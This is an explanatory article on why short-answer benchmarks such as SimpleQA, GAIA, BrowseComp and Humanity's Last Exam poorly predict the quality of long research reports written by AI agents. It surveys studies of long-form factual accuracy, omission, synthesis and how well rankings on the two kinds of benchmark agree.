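# Evaluating long research reports written by AI: why short-answer benchmarks miss report quality

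## Short-answer tests and research reports

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads sources over many steps and writes up what it finds. Companies often sell these systems as "deep research", and people use them for work such as market analyses and policy briefs. They usually produce a research report, which is a cited text of several sections on a question whose answer has no single correct wording. Developers nevertheless measure much of their progress on short-answer benchmarks, which are sets of questions with one brief answer each, marked right or wrong. A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence that an agent can find facts, but much weaker evidence that it can write a good report.

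### How a research agent answers an open question

For example, whether a mid-sized city should replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones depends on prices, winter range, charging equipment and the city's routes, so no single web page contains the answer.

The agent starts with a plan that splits the question into smaller ones. In their survey *Deep Research*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe agents that write all the sub-questions at once, agents that write each one after seeing the last result, and agents that explore several branches and prune the bad ones. Writing all the sub-questions at once is fast, but it fails when one depends on the answer to another. For example, the number of chargers a fleet needs depends on which routes a battery can cover, so an agent that looks up both in parallel may find the number for the wrong fleet.

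The agent next sends queries to a search engine and gets back titles and short extracts. The page it needs may never turn up. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, followed six agents step by step and found that 77.5% to 93.6% of their search episodes added no new evidence. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as runs that ended in a right one.

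Search returns only extracts, so the agent also has to open and read pages. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, gave an agent commands to search, open a page, and find an exact phrase on it. The agent answered 62.2% of test questions correctly with all three commands, compared with 43.9% with search alone. Even then, the agent must select what to keep, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. In Liu and Zhu's runs, search extracts took up 66% to 85% of that space, and opened documents took up at most 16%. Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, argue that too much text makes agents overlook evidence and conclude too early.

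An agent can make a different kind of error when it combines sources. If one study gives the purchase price of a bus and another gives its lifetime cost after subsidies, an agent that compares the two figures directly can draw a false conclusion even though both are correct. When it writes the report, the agent can make the recommendation hard to find or present an uncertain estimate as settled. It can also cite a page that does not contain the claim.

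Small errors also compound, as Wan and colleagues stress. If an agent gets each of twenty dependent steps right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete all twenty only about two-thirds of the time.

### Four short-answer benchmarks

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, tests plain factual knowledge (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Paid trainers wrote its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Every question needed a single answer that would not change over time, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models had to be wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so "I don't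 know" is penalized less than a wrong answer.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is closer to an assistant's daily work. It contains 466 tasks that are simple for a person but tedious. One of the easiest is to find the enrollment listed on the US National Institutes of Health website for a particular acne trial (the answer is 90). The hardest require many steps across web pages, files and images. Two extra annotators answered each question to expose ambiguities, and a program checks whether each response matches the reference answer almost exactly. At the time, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%.

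BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find but easy to check. A typical question gives several clues that together fit only one thing. One question describes a US state by its population growth, the height rank of its capitol, the year its governor married and its border with a region of a neighboring country, then asks for the state bird. The state is Idaho, and the answer is the mountain bluebird. Liu and Zhu observed an agent that misread the border clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, reinterpreted the other clues to fit and answered with a Himalayan pheasant. A model compares the final answer with the reference answer, and nothing else in the response counts towards accuracy.

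*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tests specialist knowledge with 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, leaving out those that leading models could already answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer, which a model again checks. The rules exclude questions that a simple search would solve, so the exam tests research less directly than BrowseComp does, although developers often let their models search during it.

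Scores have risen fast. Wan and colleagues listed OpenAI's deep research agent at 51.1% on BrowseComp in 2025. In October 2026 the leaderboard site Steel.dev ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 92.2%. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, measured Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% in August, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. With margins that wide, BrowseComp is no longer much help in ranking the best systems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model at release scored 13.4%; AI Stats, which collects published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 51.4% in February 2026, with search and code tools. For GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best score of 64.8% on the 165 public questions, from models that are now more than a year old.

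### Why builders keep the answers short

The main attraction of short-answer tests is that they are easier to mark. Mialon and colleagues ask how anyone would evaluate a whole book written by an AI, and they warn that a model used as the grader has biases, such as favoring whichever option comes first. Asking for a name or a number avoids most of these problems. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked SimpleQA responses and disagreed with the automatic grader on two. Still, the marking is not perfectly objective. Using a rough measure of text similarity, Liu and Zhu estimate that up to a fifth of one agent's answers that were marked wrong were close to the reference answer and differed mainly in formatting or extra wording.

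Marks that take little effort to produce are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high reward. A right-or-wrong mark supplies that reward automatically for thousands of attempts. Shi and colleagues describe a query planner that is rewarded only when the documents it finds lead another model to the correct answer.

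Correct final answers can also be used to filter training data. Li and colleagues recorded more than 97,000 runs of a strong agent, kept the roughly 55,000 that ended in a right answer and trained a smaller model to imitate them. It scored 54.8% on a browsing test. The same model trained only on failed runs scored 55.1%. In this experiment, whether a run's final answer was right was almost no guide to whether its research was worth copying. The experiment covered only one model and one training method, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

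The researchers who built these benchmarks acknowledge their limits. Wei and colleagues call it an open research question whether accuracy on short answers correlates with the ability to write long responses containing many facts. Later experiments examined this question. Mialon and colleagues concede that real users ask vaguer questions than those in GAIA, and that a useful assistant would respond by citing its sources or keeping the most trustworthy one. They grade neither behavior, nor the steps taken to reach an answer. Phan and colleagues prohibited open-ended questions and write that a high score alone would not suggest "autonomous research capabilities".

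### Separating search from answering

A BrowseComp score mixes an agent's ability to find the right page with its ability to draw the right conclusion from it. A wrong answer can come from a failure at either. The live web also changes from day to day, so nobody can repeat a test under identical conditions.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. The researchers gave a model each BrowseComp question and its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every clue, and searching for more where they did not. 830 of the 1,266 questions remained after this check. The researchers also added distractors, which are pages that a web search returns for parts of a question. The average question has 6.1 documents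 with evidence, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

With the collection fixed, an experimenter can change only the search method. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions when it searched with BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, and 35.4% with a neural search model, which matches by meaning. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave it all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, went from 10.4% with the neural search to 83.3% with the evidence documents. Because the models of 2025 could answer most questions once they had the right documents, BrowseComp mainly tested their retrieval accuracy, meaning how well they found those documents.

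Newer agents' errors are split more evenly between failing to find the answer and failing to use it once found. Liu and Zhu ran six of these agents on BrowseComp-Plus, with accuracies from 38.0% to 74.1%, and sorted every failure by whether the agent had ever retrieved a document that contained the answer. Five of the agents had not retrieved one in 52% to 64% of their failures. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, 69.2% and 68.6%, but Kimi more often failed after retrieving such a document, while DeepSeek more often failed without retrieving one. A developer who saw only the two scores could not tell that Kimi needs better reading and DeepSeek needs better searching.

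The questions are still in use, and on a larger scale: *CORE* (2026) runs them over a web collection of 553 million documents.

### What a reader wants from a report

Shi and colleagues observe that evaluators of report-writing systems look at factuality, citations, structure and coverage of key points instead of matching strings.

| What the reader wants | In the bus report | Does a short-answer score touch it? |
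|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the required content is there, whether or not it is correct | Winter range, charging and depot costs all appear | No |
| Factual accuracy: the claims are true | The price of a bus is right | Partly, one claim per question |
| Synthesis: the sources add up to a comparison, explanation or conclusion that none of them states | Cost studies on a common basis lead to a recommendation | Slightly, when an agent must combine clues |
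| Usable presentation: the reader can find and apply the content | The council can see the advice and its conditions at once | No |

Short-answer benchmarks cover factual accuracy better than other aspects of report quality, but they test it less like a report does than it seems. The examiner chooses which claims a benchmark tests, whereas an agent writing a report chooses its own and can avoid errors by making very few. A report's accuracy is therefore informative only when considered with its completeness.

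A browsing score could most easily mislead readers about how well an agent synthesizes sources. Finding Idaho requires several documents, but the clues all point to one place, and the agent can stop when they agree. The bus studies will reach different conclusions, and the agent has to explain why and decide which of them fits this city.

Short-answer tests can measure citation quality only in part. Chen and colleagues counted which documents the agents cited. With the neural search, 91.8% of the citations from OpenAI's o3 pointed to known evidence, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4.1. This shows that o3 cited relevant pages, but not that each page supports the sentence next to its citation.

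### Terms for grading reports

Since the bus report has no answer key, evaluators grade it against separate criteria. A criterion is one requirement that a grader marks as met, partly met or not met, such as "gives the range of the buses in freezing weather". A rubric is the full set of criteria with a weight for each. The grader can be a person or a language model, called a model grader (researchers often call this approach "LLM-as-a-judge"). SimpleQA and BrowseComp also use model graders, but only to compare one short answer with another.

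Evaluators then need to know whether two graders agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two graders who both mark most criteria as met will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders agree on 80 of 100 criteria, and each marks 70 as met and 30 as not met. They would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the criteria by chance alone, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

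Kendall's tau is a similar measure for rankings. It counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so if two rankings agree on five of them, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Graders can agree on how systems rank on average (system-level agreement) or on individual reports (report-level agreement). A grader can do well on systems and badly on reports, because its mistakes on single reports partly cancel out in the average. Such a grader may be good enough for choosing which agent to buy, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular report.

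## Why correct facts do not make a good report

A report can contain dozens of claims, so even a low error rate per claim can make it likely that the report contains a mistake. Suppose an agent writes 60 claims and gets each one right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that the report has no errors is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, and the average report contains 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 errors. An agent that scores 97% on short questions could therefore make at least one mistake in about five out of six reports.

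*MiroEval* (2026), a test of 13 research agents, split each report into claims and had another agent check them. Across 70 reports, OpenAI's deep research agent averaged 57 claims per report, of which 48 were right, 2.4 were wrong, and 7 could be neither confirmed nor refuted. No other agent in the test had a higher share of right claims. Kimi K2.5 averaged 79 claims per report, of which 8.5 were wrong.

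The estimate that 16% of reports are free of error assumes that errors are independent, but the average of 1.8 errors per report does not. Suppose half of an agent's reports cover familiar topics, where it gets 99% of claims right, and half cover obscure ones, where it gets 95% right. It still averages 1.8 errors per report, but about 30% of its reports are free of error, and the errors are concentrated in the rest.

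The calculation also assumes that an agent is as accurate in long answers as in short ones. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found both to be false.

### The same fact, asked alone and in a longer question

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether a model that gets a fact right when asked about it alone also gets it right in a longer answer. The test is called SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering).

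The researchers took 600 Wikipedia articles from 15 subject categories, half of them widely read and half obscure. For each article, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long question that combined them, which gave 3,000 facts. They checked every question by hand and found problems in about 2%. For the Punic Wars, the short questions ask when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted in total, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general was and what he brought into Italy. The long question asks the model to discuss the wars, covering those five points in that order.

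Sixteen small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answered both versions from memory. A model grader compared each answer with the reference answers. It agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. The grader marked any fact missing from a long answer as wrong.

For each fact k, let S_k be 1 if the short answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let L_k be the same for the long answer. For a topic with N facts (here five), the measures are:

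short accuracy F_S = (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_N) / N

long accuracy F_L = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_N) / N

alignment = (number of facts with S_k = L_k) / N

signed alignment = (facts right both times − facts wrong both times) / N

Alignment counts two wrong answers as agreement, even when they differ. For example, the First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. If a model dates it to 264–243 BCE in one answer and to 264–241 AD in the other, both answers are wrong, so the model counts as aligned on that fact.

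Most models got 30% to 50% of the facts right in either form, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model, whatever its size. A model with alignment this high can still get many facts wrong in a long answer that it gets right when asked alone. Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right when asked alone and 35% right in long answers, with an alignment of 75%. It must then get 27.5% of the facts right both times, 47.5% wrong both times, 17.5% right only when asked alone and 7.5% right only in the long answer. The 17.5% is 39% of the facts it got right when asked alone.

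Signed alignment always equals F_S + F_L − 1, so a negative value means only that the two accuracies average less than 50%. This limits what can be concluded from the result that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues present as their most critical finding, which is that signed alignment was negative for all 16 models.

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Length may not explain all of this drop. The researchers do not report short-answer accuracy for each position, so o3-mini could have put harder questions last. Models may also have skipped later items, which the grader would have marked as wrong.

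Right and wrong answers also came in runs. A model's chance of getting the next fact right rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four right answers in a row and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. If errors were independent, earlier answers would make no difference. But the runs do not prove that one error causes the next, because a model that knows little about an obscure topic will get most of its five facts wrong in any order. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also reports that models are more accurate early in an answer and that their later accuracy depends on their earlier accuracy, but this evidence is observational too.

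Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also switched off internal components in four of the smaller models, one at a time, to find which ones produced each answer. The components a model used for the short and long questions were more alike when it got the fact right in both forms than when it got it right in only one. From this similarity alone, a simple statistical model could tell the two cases apart about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The long question therefore seems to change how a model retrieves a fact, as well as how it words the answer.

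A research agent is usually much larger than these models, and it can read a date on a web page instead of recalling it. The drop from 51.3% to 30.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy an agent loses over the course of a report.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, again without search. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each text into single claims and compared each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page did not support the claim, the checker ran a Google search.

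Factual accuracy, which the researchers call factual precision, fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the descriptions. The error rate in biographies therefore rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a biography five times as long contains between eight and nine times as many errors. The checker disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

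Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible explanations on the biographies.

Error propagation occurs when an early mistake leads to later ones. To test for it, the researchers changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The changes lowered the first sentence's accuracy from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence). In unaltered biographies, the claim right after an error was slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no clear effect on later claims.

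The researchers found no support for another explanation, that a model becomes less reliable the more it has already written. They had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early or personal life, followed by 200 words about the person's career. The career section was about 92.5% accurate however long the first section was.

The remaining explanation is what Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up the facts it can recall reliably and fills the remaining space with less reliable details. They compared texts of about 400 words on one topic with texts of the same length split evenly between two. GPT-4o was 86.0% accurate when it wrote about early life and career in separate texts, and 88.3% accurate when it covered both in one. Other pairs of topics gave similar gains. Because the texts were the same length, the gain must come from writing less about each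 topic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause.

The planted mistakes are the best evidence here on what causes the runs in SLAQ. They suggest that runs arise mostly because a model knows some topics better than others. But the two experiments are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o could leave out facts it was unsure of, while the SLAQ questions specified exactly which facts the models should give.

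The agents in *MiroEval* that made more claims tended to get a smaller share of them right, even though being able to search for more facts should weaken this effect. One exception was MiroThinker-H1, which averaged 65 claims per report and got only 2.3 of them wrong.

### Writing from supplied sources

An agent that has good sources still has to get their content into the report. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this step by supplying the sources. It started from published survey papers, mostly in computer science. A survey paper reviews the research on a subject, so it is close to a research report written by experts.

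For each survey, a language model wrote a request that the survey would answer and drafted a checklist of the survey's contents. Six experts then edited the drafts and kept 96 of 322 candidate tasks. A checklist has about 200 items on average (the paper gives both 198.5 and 199.7). Roughly 128 concern content, such as the methods and datasets that the survey covers. The other 72 or so concern structure that the request specifies, such as a table listing the size and origin of each dataset.

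The tested models received the papers in the survey's own bibliography, so a failed search could not lower their scores, but they could still lose information while reading. The papers for a single task often totaled more than a million words, more than most models can process at once, so another model first summarized each paper. The tested models then wrote their reports in one of two ways. In the single-pass procedure, the model wrote the whole report at once from all the summaries. In the staged procedure, it planned the sections, chose the important papers for each one, read those papers in full, took notes, wrote the section and then polished the whole report.

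A model grader gave each checklist item 1 point if the report covered it correctly, 0 if the report left it out and −1 if the report got it wrong. The items are in groups, and each group has a threshold for full marks:

group score = min(1, total points / threshold)

For example, a group might list ten methods and have a threshold of eight. A report that describes seven correctly, gets one wrong and omits two scores (7 − 1) / 8 = 75% for that group. The overall score is a weighted average over the groups.

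| Model | Overall score, single pass | Overall score, staged | Precision, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 17.3% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3% | 33.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8% | 35.5% | 92.9% |

Precision here is the share of the items mentioned in a report that are correct. In the staged procedure, GPT-5.2 often failed at the polishing step by writing that a section was unchanged instead of reproducing it. On the 59 tasks without this fault, it scored 37.0%, the highest figure in the study.

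These reports were right about more than 90% of the checklist items they mentioned, yet the best of them earned little more than a third of the available marks. They lost most of the rest by leaving things out. The original surveys scored 96.1% under the same marking, so the checklists and grader do not explain the low scores.

A score of 37% does not mean a report is 37% as good as a human one, because each checklist records what one team of experts chose to include. A second team with the same sources would also omit many of the 200 items, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many.

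Comparisons between the two procedures are safer, since both used the same sources and checklists. Writing in stages raised every model's overall score, by as much as 11 percentage points. But GPT-5.2 met fewer of the structural requirements when it wrote in stages, 26.2% compared with 36.1% in a single pass. On the 59 tasks without the polishing fault, it met 28.4% in stages.

Newer models that do their own searching also leave out much of what they find. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 24 research questions, using a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The researchers checked a list of relevant facts against the material each model retrieved, and then against its report. Of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material, 47.0% were not fully covered in the report. The models kept 66% to 90% of the facts closest to the main subject, but only 16% to 46% of those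 three Wikipedia links away.

Writing can matter a lot, even between models from the same family. Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max retrieved about the same amount of relevant material, but Qwen3.7 Plus kept 36.4% of the facts and Qwen3.8 Max kept 65.6%. Length probably explains part of the difference, since Qwen3.7 Plus's reports were less than half as long.

Good writers leave things out on purpose, so some of this loss is desirable, but losing essential facts is more worrying. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a team's entry in a long-running series of search evaluations, traced the facts labeled as vital for each question. In development tests, the retrieved documents covered 98.4% of these facts, and the passages the system selected from those documents covered 71.0%. The answers, of about 1,000 words each, supported only 36.3%. The last figure uses a stricter measure, which may explain part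 of the final drop, but even a version that worked from the reference list of facts reached only 48.1%.

### What a report can lose when every fact is right

A report can also state every necessary fact correctly and still be of little use. For example, the council deciding whether to replace its diesel buses might receive either of these two passages (the figures are invented).

> **Passage A.** Electric buses run for 240 miles on a charge in mild weather and 150 miles in freezing weather. They are quieter than diesel buses. The city's buses last 12 years. A manufacturer that left out the cost of chargers calculated that an electric bus repays its extra price in 9 years. Buses drive less than 130 miles a day on seven in ten of the city's routes. The city owns no chargers. A transit agency that included chargers calculated that repayment takes 14 years.

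> **Passage B.** The city could run electric buses on seven in ten of its routes, but it should not expect to save money. On those routes a bus drives less than 130 miles a day, and an electric bus runs for 150 miles on a charge even in freezing weather (240 in mild weather). A manufacturer calculated that an electric bus repays its extra price in 9 years, but it left out the cost of chargers, and the city owns none. A transit agency that included chargers calculated 14 years, which is longer than the 12 years that the city's buses last. Electric buses are also quieter than diesel ones, and the council must decide what that is worth.

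Both passages give the same facts, so a fact-checker would find them equally accurate, and they would score the same on a checklist of those facts. Passage B adds only conclusions that the facts support, but these make it far more useful to the council.

Passage B gives the most space to what affects the decision. It opens with the advice and puts the range in mild weather in parentheses, because that figure matters little here. Passage A gives every fact the same weight, so the council has to work out which ones matter. In a full report the writer must also decide what to leave out, and a checklist that only adds marks for included facts gives no credit for doing this well.

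Passage A also lacks comparison. It says that a bus needs 14 years to repay its extra price and that a bus lasts 12 years, but never compares the two figures. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes the same weakness in its own agent, which gathers its material before it writes. When the agent wrote a whole report in one go, the report tended to read like "a mere list of facts", without explanation or deeper analysis. The agent was therefore set up to write an outline first and then one section at a time.

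An agent can rank much higher on synthesis than on factual accuracy, or the reverse. In *MiroEval*, a model grader scored each report's synthesis separately from its factual accuracy. Kimi K2.5 came second of the 13 agents on synthesis but third from last on factual accuracy. Manus 1.6 Max came last on synthesis but sixth on factual accuracy. A developer who checked only the facts would prefer Manus to Kimi and would not see how much weaker its synthesis was.

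A report can most easily mislead without stating anything false when its sources conflict. If a report gave the council only the manufacturer's 9 years, it could describe and cite that calculation correctly, and the council would still expect savings that are unlikely to come. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined records of agents at work and identified mishandling of conflicting sources as one of three main kinds of error in report writing. An agent may rely on the sources it found early or the ones that stood out, instead of checking conflicting sources against each other. The paper also describes agents that drift from the question as they collect more material, and agents that fill gaps in the evidence with unsupported claims.

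Agents differ widely in how well they handle contradictions between sources. The *MiroEval* grader also used the agents' research records to score how well each one identified and resolved these contradictions. On text-only tasks, the scores ranged from 54.2 out of 100 for Doubao to 86.4 for MiroThinker-H1.

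## Whether short-answer scores predict report scores

Someone choosing between research agents wants to know whether the one with the higher short-answer score will also write better reports. Experiments that train agents on short-answer questions give the most direct evidence, because they show how this training affects the agents' reports.

### Reports from agents trained on short answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters to write reports and compared it with earlier open agents, which had been trained mainly on questions with one short answer. They used rubrics to grade every agent's full reports on four long-form benchmarks: ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature), HealthBench (health), ResearchQA (scholarly questions) and DeepResearch Bench (general topics).

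| System | Training for research | Average of the four | Average without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | Mainly short answers | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | Mainly short answers | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | None | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | Mainly short answers | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DR Tulu (8B) | Both kinds, then long answers only | 65.6 | 58.0 |

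ASearcher and Search-R1 scored far below Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that simply received search results and wrote an answer. ASearcher's average includes a score of −13.0 on HealthBench, which deducts marks for harmful statements.

One possible explanation is that the earlier open agents did not cite sources, so they scored zero on the citation part of ScholarQA-CS2. Without that benchmark (last column of the table), DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, but ASearcher and Search-R1 remain more than 20 points below Qwen3-8B. Missing citations therefore explain much of DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi, but not why ASearcher and Search-R1 score below Qwen3-8B.

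The agents also have different base models, so ASearcher and Search-R1 may have started as weaker writers. Shao and colleagues made two comparisons that avoid this problem. In one, they let Qwen3-8B run its own searches over many steps, without extra training. Its average on three short-answer tests rose from 26.8 to 47.5, while its long-form average fell from 36.5 to 31.9 (or from 35.3 to 23.5 without ScholarQA-CS2).

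The other comparison used WebThinker, an agent with 32 billion parameters. It averaged 28.9 on the long-form benchmarks in its normal mode and 50.2 in a mode that has it write a report in fixed steps. A low report score can therefore come from how a model is run as well as what it has learned.

Tongyi's score of 50.0 shows that short-answer training does not necessarily ruin an agent's reports. But Tongyi is about four times the size of ASearcher and Search-R1, and its size may have prevented that harm.

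### What carries over from one kind of training to the other

Shao and colleagues first trained DR Tulu to imitate about 16,000 example runs by GPT-5 on a mixture of short-answer and long-form questions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on long-form questions only, using rubric scores as the reward.

The second stage of DR Tulu's training contained no short-answer questions, yet it raised the short-answer average from 58.0 to 61.3. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, which tests navigation through a website's pages (31.9 to 39.0). The SimpleQA score barely changed (75.5 to 75.9). Training on report writing may therefore have made the model better at navigating the web. But the model had already been trained on short answers in the first stage, so the experiment does not show that long-form training alone is enough to raise short-answer scores.

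Shao and colleagues also repeated the first stage twice, leaving out one kind of example each time. Scores fell substantially on all four long-form benchmarks when they removed the long-form examples. Removing the short-answer examples left long-form scores about the same but lowered short-answer scores, especially on questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia. The researchers conclude that short-answer training alone "does not reliably transfer" to open-ended research.

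A later agent transferred very well. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, took Tongyi DeepResearch and trained it further on short-answer questions only, keeping just the runs in which the main agent reached the right answer. Its BrowseComp score rose from 43.4% to 68.1%, and its average on the same four long-form benchmarks rose from 50.0 to 64.2, close to DR Tulu's 65.6. Without ScholarQA-CS2, the average rose from 51.2 to 59.1, which is about level with DR Tulu's 58.0. (Lan and colleagues used samples of 200 questions from two of the benchmarks, so a difference of one point means little.)

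SearchSwarm's training questions had short answers. The agent split each question into parts and handed them to copies of itself, which returned reports with a citation for every important conclusion. The main agent then had to write a full explanation with citations, even if the question asked only for a name. Lan and colleagues suggest that this practice at writing, together with practice at dividing up a problem, explains the better reports. They did not test the two separately, and SearchSwarm's ability to delegate during the test may account for some of the gain. Still, their result makes it hard to blame short-answer questions themselves for poor reports, and what an agent has to write while answering them may matter more.

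The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions within one model. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with 35 billion parameters on both checkable and open-ended tasks. Imitating example runs raised most of its scores on checkable tasks but made its reports worse than those of the model it started from. Reinforcement learning then improved the reports substantially but slightly lowered the scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. A version with only 2 billion parameters did about as well on those two benchmarks as some much larger systems, but its reports were much worse.

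High report scores do not guarantee success on checkable tasks either. DR Tulu beat Tongyi on DeepResearch Bench, 45.5 to 40.5. But on Mind2Web 2, which checks an answer against explicit requirements and its cited pages, Xie and colleagues measured DR Tulu at 1.6% and Tongyi at 16.7%.

*DR Tulu 2*, a late-2026 successor to DR Tulu, does not settle whether short-answer scores predict report scores. Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model entirely by reinforcement learning, using stored collections of web pages, company filings and scientific papers instead of live search. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, slightly above Tongyi, which is more than seven times its size. Across ten benchmarks it averaged 49.3, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier open agent, but that average pools different kinds of task, so it cannot show whether reports improved along with short answers.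 The training results are more informative, because scores also rose on benchmarks outside science and finance as the researchers added first one field and then the other to the training. This suggests that varied practice helps an agent generally.

### Comparing published rankings

Another way to test the prediction is to rank the same systems by both kinds of score and calculate Kendall's tau. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (Bai, Bing and colleagues, March 2026) gives BrowseComp scores for a range of models and report scores for 13 research agents, with nine systems in both lists. The report score is the average of a quality score and a factual accuracy score on 50 automatically generated questions.

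| System | BrowseComp | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 81.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.4 | 70.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| GLM-5 | 75.9 | 69.4 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 67.9 | 76.9 |

The two rankings agree on 19 of the 36 pairs of systems and disagree on 17, so

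tau = (19 − 17) / 36 ≈ 0.06

In this set, then, knowing which of two systems did better on BrowseComp is almost no help in guessing which wrote better reports.

This is weak evidence about agents in general. Two unrelated rankings of nine systems will produce a tau between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time, so a value near zero cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Three of the nine systems also belong to MiroMind, the company that ran the comparison. Two of those three have the lowest BrowseComp scores but rank third and fourth on reports. Without MiroMind's three systems, tau is (9 − 6) / 15, or 0.2.

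For the other companies' systems, the BrowseComp column gives scores for models, while the report column gives scores for commercial products built on those models, which may use different tools and instructions. MiroThinker-H1 scored 88.2 on BrowseComp with four times its usual computing budget. With its usual budget it scored 85.9, the same as Gemini. All nine systems date from March 2026 or earlier, and several of the companies have since released stronger models.

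How well short-answer scores predict report scores can depend on the report benchmark. Xie and colleagues list seven systems with scores on both BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, and the two rankings agree on 19 of 21 pairs (tau = 0.81). They also list five systems with scores on both BrowseComp and another report benchmark, LiveResearchBench. Those two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on five, so tau is 0.

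These calculations use QUEST-35B's BrowseComp score of 64.6%, which it reached when it could discard its accumulated text and start over whenever it ran out of space. Without that option it scored 45.5%. Using the lower score leaves the first tau at 0.81 and raises the second to 0.2.

Four of the systems have scores on both report benchmarks, which rank only four of the six pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.33). No short-answer test can predict both rankings where they differ.

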